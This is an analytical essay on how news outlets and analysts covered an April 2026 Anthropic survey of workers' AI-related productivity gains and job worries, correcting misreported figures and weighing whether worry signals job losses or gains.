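Reporters picked up the April study on the day it came out, and several led with the contrast between occupations. Cát Tiên, in *Anthropic reveals concerns about rising jobs in the technology industry*, an article for the Vietnamese newspaper Lao Dong, opened with software engineers being more worried than teachers about losing their jobs. (The English title is garbled, since nobody was concerned about a rising number of jobs.)

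Anthropic had used the same two occupations as its example but gave no percentages for them in the text. The gap between them is probably only a few percentage points, which is hard to guess from a headline. The newsletter Ninzaverse predicted that everyone would quote this result, but it preferred the U-shaped link between speed and worry, which it called "the weird finding".

Other writers led with both higher productivity and higher anxiety. Computerworld called this "the AI workplace paradox" in an article that CIO (2026) republished on 24 April. Ellis (2026), in *Anthropic Survey Reveals AI Job Displacement Fears Amid Productivity Gains*, described a "dual narrative" in which AI tools raise productivity while "intensifying" concerns about displacement. Anthropic had interviewed people only once, so the survey could not show whether their concerns had intensified.

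"Paradox" is a bit misleading too. Most respondents who talked about their productivity reported a gain, and a fifth of all respondents mentioned displacement, but these could have been largely different people. Only the U-shaped result relates the two in the same people, and it isn't very puzzling. As The Decoder put it, people who see how quickly AI handles their tasks start to wonder how long the job will last.

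A week after the study, Fortune (2026) described a similar puzzle in industry-level data. Output had accelerated sharply in industries that use AI heavily, while employment there had followed broadly the same trends as elsewhere. Fortune concluded that AI was augmenting workers rather than displacing them, and asked why they resented it. But an industry can keep its headcount steady while hiring fewer beginners, so some workers may have had more reason to resent AI than the totals suggest.

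Unlike most coverage, The Decoder led with new abilities and warned readers about the sample at the start. It also found it unsurprising that most benefits went to users themselves, since the sample had no enterprise users. It overstated two details. It wrote that 48% had named new abilities as the "biggest benefit", although Anthropic hadn't asked anyone to rank benefits, and that "many" low-wage workers were using AI for side projects, where Anthropic had written "in some cases".

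### Two analysts' advice to employers

Computerworld asked two technology analysts what the results meant for companies. One of them, Thomas Randall, research director at Info-Tech Research Group, contrasted the study with reports from Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund and the World Economic Forum. He said those organizations estimate what share of tasks AI could theoretically do in the future, while Anthropic was measuring what workers experience now.

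Randall's claim is only partly right. In Anthropic's March analysis, nearly four in five of the respondents who raised displacement expected it but hadn't seen it, so most of these worries were forecasts too. They came from workers instead of economists, which matters because workers know their own tasks. The responses Randall described as "real time" were also more than four months old when he spoke.

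Randall added that people who use AI for tasks outside their expertise seem to feel better about it than people who use it to do their existing job faster, so he advised technology leaders to introduce AI in ways that extend what their staff can do. The web text of the April report shows that worry rises with how much AI speeds up people's work, but it doesn't compare worry between people who gained new abilities and people who didn't. Founders are probably common among those who gained new abilities, and they may feel better because they work for themselves.

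Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, described a similar effect on employees. When tasks become easier, he said, roles absorb neighbouring tasks and expectations rise, so effort shifts instead of shrinking. Randall's advice could lead to work people choose, like the landscaper's music application, or to new duties a manager adds to the old ones. Both extend an employee's abilities, but she may enjoy the added duties much less.

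Gogia also warned that extra output can create a backlog of decisions that people still have to make. Anthropic later ran into this problem itself. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their Claude agents produced. Employees built tools to keep track of the agents, which was new work created by using AI.

His main warning was about beginners. Documentation, basic coding and routine analysis are among the tasks most exposed to AI, and many people enter an occupation by doing them. Once AI does these tasks, companies have less need to hire newcomers, and "the path into the job" begins to disappear.

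Companies that hire fewer juniors may not notice the damage for years. Suppose a firm hires ten juniors a year and needs five years to turn a junior into an expert. If it cuts its intake to four, it saves six salaries immediately, but the number of new experts each year stays the same for five years before falling by 60%.

Gogia was making his own argument, since the interview script had no question about hiring. Later evidence supports the first half of his argument. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people interviewed at 58 companies that use Claude described few layoffs but reduced hiring. The sample includes only Anthropic's customers, but the pattern agrees with the payroll data on young workers. Wilmers and colleagues report that hiring managers at Anthropic increasingly emphasize autonomy and judgment over technical expertise and implementation. This puts beginners at a disadvantage,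 because they usually start with implementation and acquire judgment as they work.

The shortage of experts is a forecast, and it assumes that companies will need about as many mid-level experts in the early 2030s as they do now. If AI can do much of that work by then, there may be no shortage, though that would hardly help the juniors.

### Misreported figures

The worst errors appeared on the day of publication. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Research* (2026) reported four figures that do not appear in the web text of Anthropic's report. It reported that 62% of participants were optimistic about AI raising productivity and creating jobs, 48% worried about displacement and inequality, 70% of 18- to 34-year-olds expected AI to improve their careers, and 51% of respondents had concerns about data privacy.

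The 48% figure is incompatible with Anthropic's main text, in which one fifth of respondents voiced concern about displacement. Even the broader March category, which includes inequality, came to only 22.3%. Blockchain.News also described younger respondents as more hopeful and people over 55 as worried about their skills becoming obsolete. This nearly reverses Anthropic's finding that early-career respondents worried more about their jobs than senior ones did.

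Anthropic's text does report that 48% of those who talked about productivity mentioned new abilities. Blockchain.News may have attached that figure to the wrong finding, or the match may be a coincidence. According to the site's timestamps, it published the article by Ellis one minute later. That article correctly reports that early-career workers were among the most concerned.

Other errors came from rewording. CIO reported that a fifth of respondents were concerned about displacement and that they described automation taking over their job or parts of it. That fifth also includes people who worried only in the abstract or about someone else's job. Okoone's *Workers face an AI-driven productivity–anxiety paradox*, a company blog post with the same figures and a title much like that of CIO's article, went further, reporting that one in five "said automation is already taking over part of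 their work". In Anthropic's March analysis, only 4% had seen any displacement, including other people's.

Both articles also presented the 48% figure for new abilities and the 40% figure for speed as shares of all users or workers. Anthropic calculated them only among people who explicitly mentioned productivity effects. If those people were the 58% of respondents who gave a clear indication about their productivity, then about 28% of all respondents mentioned new abilities and about 23% mentioned speed.

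Bhati (2026) wrote in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle*, a review of AI systems that write software, that roughly one fifth of "workers in AI-exposed jobs" voiced concern about displacement, but the figure covers all respondents. Combining this error with the threefold difference in worry between the most and least exposed quarters would imply that about 20% of exposed workers and 7% of unexposed workers were worried. Both percentages would be wrong, because the one-fifth figure comes from the survey's wide measure of worry and the threefold difference from its narrow one.

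Eberly, in *Increased AI Exposure Is Changing Perceptions of Job Security and Productivity*, was more careful about who the percentages referred to, but changed percentage points to percent, writing that every 10% increase in exposure raises the sense of job risk by about 1.3%. Read literally, this means that in an occupation with 50% exposure where 8% of people feel threatened, raising exposure to 55% would raise the threatened share to 8.1%. On Anthropic's line, a 10-point increase in exposure, to 60%, would raise that share by 1.3 points, to 9.3%.

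Eberly's version doesn't fit the threefold difference, which he also reports. If exposure averaged 5% in the bottom quarter and 45% in the top one, it would take about 23 successive increases of 10% to get from one to the other. With a 1.3% rise each time, worry would end up only about 1.35 times as high:

1.013²³ ≈ 1.35

He also called the link between speed and worry "a clear upward trend", which leaves out the artists and writers at the other end of the U-shaped curve.

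### Worry as a sign of new jobs

One could read the results hopefully, as a sign that AI will create more jobs than it destroys. On this reading, people worry most where AI is changing work fastest. Many users also say that AI lets them do new things, and some are starting businesses. Earlier technologies destroyed some jobs but created more, so new jobs could be about to appear where people are most worried.

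The historical premise is the strongest. Polemic Paine (2026), in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, points out that about nine in ten working Americans farmed in 1790 and under 2% do today. A farmer who had foreseen this decline would have expected mass unemployment, because he couldn't have pictured the jobs his descendants would do. Workers can usually see which tasks a machine is taking over, but not what people will want to buy once those tasks are cheap. Their worry about job loss therefore doesn't rule out later job growth.

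But history doesn't settle what AI will do. People moved into new jobs partly because the machines of the time couldn't do them. Polemic Paine was responding to Tao Lin of Anthropic's safeguards team, who thinks that by about late 2027 AI may be as good as top specialists in nearly all fields. If Lin is right, AI might also do many of the new jobs.

The interviews add little to the historical argument, because Anthropic didn't count jobs lost or created. The entrepreneurs in the sample had chosen to use Claude and to talk about it, so their numbers can't show how common such businesses are. Their businesses also may not add jobs. The delivery driver may keep delivering while he builds his online shop, and the shop may take customers from another one.

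Suppose AI helps 1,000 people start businesses, and 900 of them keep their old jobs. The other 100 leave theirs, and their employers refill 60 of the vacancies with people who would otherwise be out of work. The new businesses hire 50 more such people, while competitors cut 80 jobs. The net gain is 30 jobs:

100 new full-time founders − 40 unfilled vacancies + 50 hires − 80 jobs lost at competitors = 30

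With slightly stronger competition, the 1,000 businesses would have reduced employment.

Some commentators argue that AI is creating jobs, but they use employment data. *The 'AI kills jobs' myth is collapsing* (Leamer, 2026) points to employment rising alongside automation. That is evidence against a general collapse in employment, but employment could have risen for other reasons. *Young people should be optimistic about AI* (Burgess, 2026) cites an estimate by The Economist that AI has created about a million US jobs and destroyed about 200,000, a net gain of 800,000. A net figure is the right kind of measure for this claim because it counts both jobs created and jobs destroyed.

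To check such an estimate, researchers would need data on self-employment and records of jobs gained and lost at each workplace, including workplaces that open or close. They would also have to estimate what employment would have been without AI, for example by comparing similar firms or regions that adopted it at different times.

The studies that find fewer young people in exposed jobs can't show whether AI has reduced employment overall, because they compare exposed occupations with unexposed ones. If AI left the number of programmers unchanged but created 100,000 jobs for electricians who wire data centres, such a comparison would show programmers' employment falling relative to electricians', even though nobody had lost a job and total employment had risen.

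### Worry as proof of coming losses

Other writers took the worry about job loss as confirmation that jobs are in danger. Cát Tiên wrote that it reflected "the increasingly clear impact of technology". Rocking Robots went further. It described the greater concern in exposed roles as "proving people's intuitions track the data" and said workers already know what the data shows.

Anthropic had written that people's intuitions track the *usage* data, and leaving out the word "usage" changes the claim. Usage data shows that people have Claude do programming tasks, not that programmers are losing their jobs.

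Still, the pessimistic reading has some support. As Gogia said in CIO, sentiment changes faster than company structure, so worry could be an early sign. A few respondents had already lost work to AI. Hiring of young people into occupations exposed to AI has also slowed, although the slowdown began before the interviews and AI may not be the main cause.

People could also have picked up the worry from others. Smith (2026) writes in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* that almost everyone he knows in San Francisco's tech world believes, mostly as "an article of faith", that AI's main economic effect is to displace people. He adds that AI companies have spent years predicting that their products would make many people economically obsolete.

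Even in the most exposed quarter, probably at least 85% of respondents did not describe a threat to their own job. Some of them were surely worried and didn't mention it, but anyone who treats the minority's worry as a reliable forecast should also account for the people who didn't voice any.

A simple calculation shows how little the worry reveals about total employment. Suppose someone thinks net job losses and net job gains are equally likely. If AI were going to destroy more jobs than it created, there might be a 95% chance of finding more worry in exposed occupations. If it were going to create more, the chance might still be 90%, since programmers would see AI doing their tasks either way. After seeing the survey result, the probability of net losses should rise from 50% to only about 51%:

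0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51

The worry may be more informative about the exposed occupations than about employment in general. As a made-up example, if the chance of finding this pattern were 90% when those occupations were going to shrink and 60% when they weren't, finding it should raise the probability of shrinkage from 50% to 60%. Workers could therefore be partly right about their own occupation without knowing much about overall employment. The farmer of 1790 would have been right to expect far fewer farming jobs, but wrong to expect that people would have nothing else to do.
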